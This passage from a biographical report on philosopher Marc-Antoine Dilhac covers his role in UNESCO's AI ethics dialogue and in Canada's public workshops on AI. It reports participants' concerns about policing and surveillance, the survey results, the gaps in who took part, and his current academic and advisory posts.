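They cautioned that nobody yet knew whether these would remain in the final text. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), the secretariat spent January and February 2021 reviewing further comments and proposed changes on the draft, and experts nominated by governments considered the text in April and June. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it that November, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

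On the available evidence, the dialogue was one of several sources for the second draft of the Recommendation, and nobody has shown that a particular clause of the adopted text depends on it. The Declaration's website presents the Recommendation as the result of the participants' report and the experts' work, but this overstates their role because it leaves out the survey, the regional meetings and the negotiations between states. Similar themes in the final text do not establish the dialogue's influence. In the preamble, for example, UNESCO (2021) recognises the effects of AI on communication and information, but these were among the agency's own fields and within the scope of the first draft.

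### The Canadian Open Dialogue

Meanwhile Dilhac had begun similar work for the federal government. On 12 June 2020 the Government of Canada launched a Public Awareness Working Group under its advisory council to raise public awareness of AI and foster trust in it. Dilhac co-chaired the group, at first with Catherine Riddell, a vice-president of CIFAR. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Public Awareness Working Group*, Elissa Strome, who directed the national AI strategy at CIFAR, succeeded Riddell in November 2021.

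The group surveyed 1,222 adults online in November 2020 to choose topics for discussion. It then held 19 virtual workshops between March and May 2021, in partnership with CIFAR and Algora Lab. Dilhac co-chaired the group, directed Algora Lab and held a CIFAR research chair. The group's report, *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2022), is frank, but it is partly an organiser's account of his own work.

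The workshops had 437 participants. Thirteen sessions for the general public attracted 288 people from six provinces, out of 750 who had registered. Six shorter sessions involved 149 secondary-school pupils. Trained university students led the discussions, using hypothetical cases that included a portable medical laboratory, a robot artist and a system for making slaughterhouses more efficient.

Participants were most worried about policing. In all nine sessions on the subject, they called for strict control of AI for mass surveillance and for predicting criminal behaviour, and some suggested a complete ban. They doubted that officials would overrule a system's recommendation, even one the officials disagreed with. They complained that predicting crime did nothing about its causes, and some proposed using AI to improve crisis response or psychological help instead. More generally, participants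 warned against turning to technical solutions for social problems. For systems that might seriously harm people or deprive them of basic rights, they wanted the government to follow a form of the precautionary principle, under which it may restrict a technology before there is scientific proof of danger.

This did not make them hostile to AI. In a survey after the public workshops, 74 per cent agreed that its social benefits were significant, but only 42 per cent thought that the benefits outweighed the negative effects, while 17 per cent thought the opposite and 41 per cent had no opinion. Some 71 per cent thought people could trust AI if public authorities regulated it in proportion to the risk. For most respondents, then, the trust that the group had a mandate to foster depended on regulation. These percentages need caution, because the online survey was voluntary and only 128 people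 completed it. Several participants also objected that the question about benefits assumed everyone wanted AI to be adopted.

The working group acknowledged that some groups were missing or underrepresented. Among adult participants who gave their details, 91 per cent had a university degree, and only one person had neither a degree nor a college diploma. The organisers had written to more than 350 community organisations and published the plain-language guide so that people would not feel unqualified to attend, but concluded that the guide had not attracted people without a university education or an existing interest in AI. The three-hour sessions, held in English or French, also excluded many people with caring duties, poor internet connections or limited command of either language. Most of the youth sessions took place in Montréal, three of them at one girls' school. The group had hoped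 to hold Indigenous workshops but held none, which it attributed to a lack of time, resources and existing relationships.

The participants were far more educated than the population the organisers meant to hear from, as they had been in Montréal in 2018 and in the UNESCO dialogue. Social diversity was, however, one of Dilhac and Abrassart's conditions for good deliberation.

The group's eight recommendations respond partly to this failure. The group asked the government to pay for a national network to help communities run their own workshops, fund inclusion in public engagement for ten years and extend affordable high-speed internet. It also proposed a free online course on AI, regular questions about AI in national surveys, and public dialogues in which people would help develop policy that could limit the technology as well as enable it. In October 2025 more than 160 civil-society organisations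 and experts criticised a later federal consultation on AI for taking the opposite approach. Obvia reports that the consultation gave people 30 days to respond and relied on a survey largely about economic effects. Karine Gentelet, Obvia's scientific director for civil-society collaboration, was among the signatories.

### Dilhac's views on AI since 2019

Dilhac has published most of his work on AI in these years with colleagues, so his views are hard to separate from theirs. The 2021 article on the UNESCO dialogue is the clearest statement on AI and democracy under his name. Like his 2018 chapter with Abrassart, it favors deliberation over collecting the opinions people already hold. It adds that deliberation makes a decision legitimate because the reasons for the decision are known and accessible to everyone, a requirement close to the idea of public reason in his earlier philosophy.

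The article also describes ethics as both a set of norms and a collective way of being that aims at a common good. This fits less easily with Dilhac's philosophy, since he had opposed De Briey's idea of official deliberation about the good life. The two positions are compatible if the common good consists only of fair rules for using a technology. But participants who ask whether a machine should make art, or whether a school should automate some of its teaching, are discussing what makes a life go well.

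During the pandemic, Dilhac contributed to a guide by Carl-Maria Mörch, a colleague at Algora Lab, on the responsible use of AI in mental health. The guide takes developers through four fictional cases. Mila also lists among his publications *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, a collective report that argues for building ethical reflection and dialogue into every stage of AI development and uses the Montréal Declaration's method as an example. Its contributors include Daniel Weinstock, Dilhac's former postdoctoral supervisor.

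The texts from this period deal mainly with present or near-term harms. The Algora Lab guide of 2021 lists threats to privacy, freedom of choice, equal treatment, jobs and the environment, as well as the difficulty of explaining what algorithms do. Its introduction raises the question of what would happen if people lost control over the development of these technologies. But the team, writing before ChatGPT was released, described "general" AI, able to perform many different tasks as people do, as still far off. In their message introducing the Canadian report, Dilhac and Riddell cite ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 as evidence of both new benefits and potential misuse. They also write that AI often develops faster than the public can follow.

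There is no known statement by Dilhac from 2025 or 2026 on catastrophic risk from advanced AI or on Bengio's warnings about it. His work with Bengio on the Declaration does not indicate his current view on either.

### Present posts

Dilhac is an associate professor of philosophy at the Université de Montréal and an associate academic member of Mila, according to his Mila profile, as it appeared online in January 2026. The profile also lists him as the current holder of the CIFAR chair, but dates the chair 2019–2024. CIFAR still listed him as a chair holder in May 2025, without an end date. CIFAR may have renewed or extended the appointment, or the two organisations may not have updated their websites.

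It is also unclear whether Algora Lab is still active. Its best-documented projects date from 2020 and 2021. Dilhac was still using the title of director in March 2024, when he took part in a session on AI, geopolitics and sustainable development at the DeepFest conference. The conference's speaker note also describes him as a member of the federal advisory council and co-chair of its working group. Mila listed both federal roles in January 2026. The government still had his biography online that July, but the text is undated and could be as old as November 2021, so it does not prove that he still serves.

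Mila also lists him as co-director of deliberation at Obvia and as a member of the OECD's network of AI experts. The OECD still listed him in the network in September 2025, but its biography of him said he had "recently joined" Mila, where he had been a member since at least October 2019. The only evidence for two other international roles is a set of biographical notes with nearly identical wording. According to these notes, he supervised and analysed a European consultation in 2021 for the Council of Europe's committee on AI, which was preparing a legal instrument to regulate the technology, and served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.
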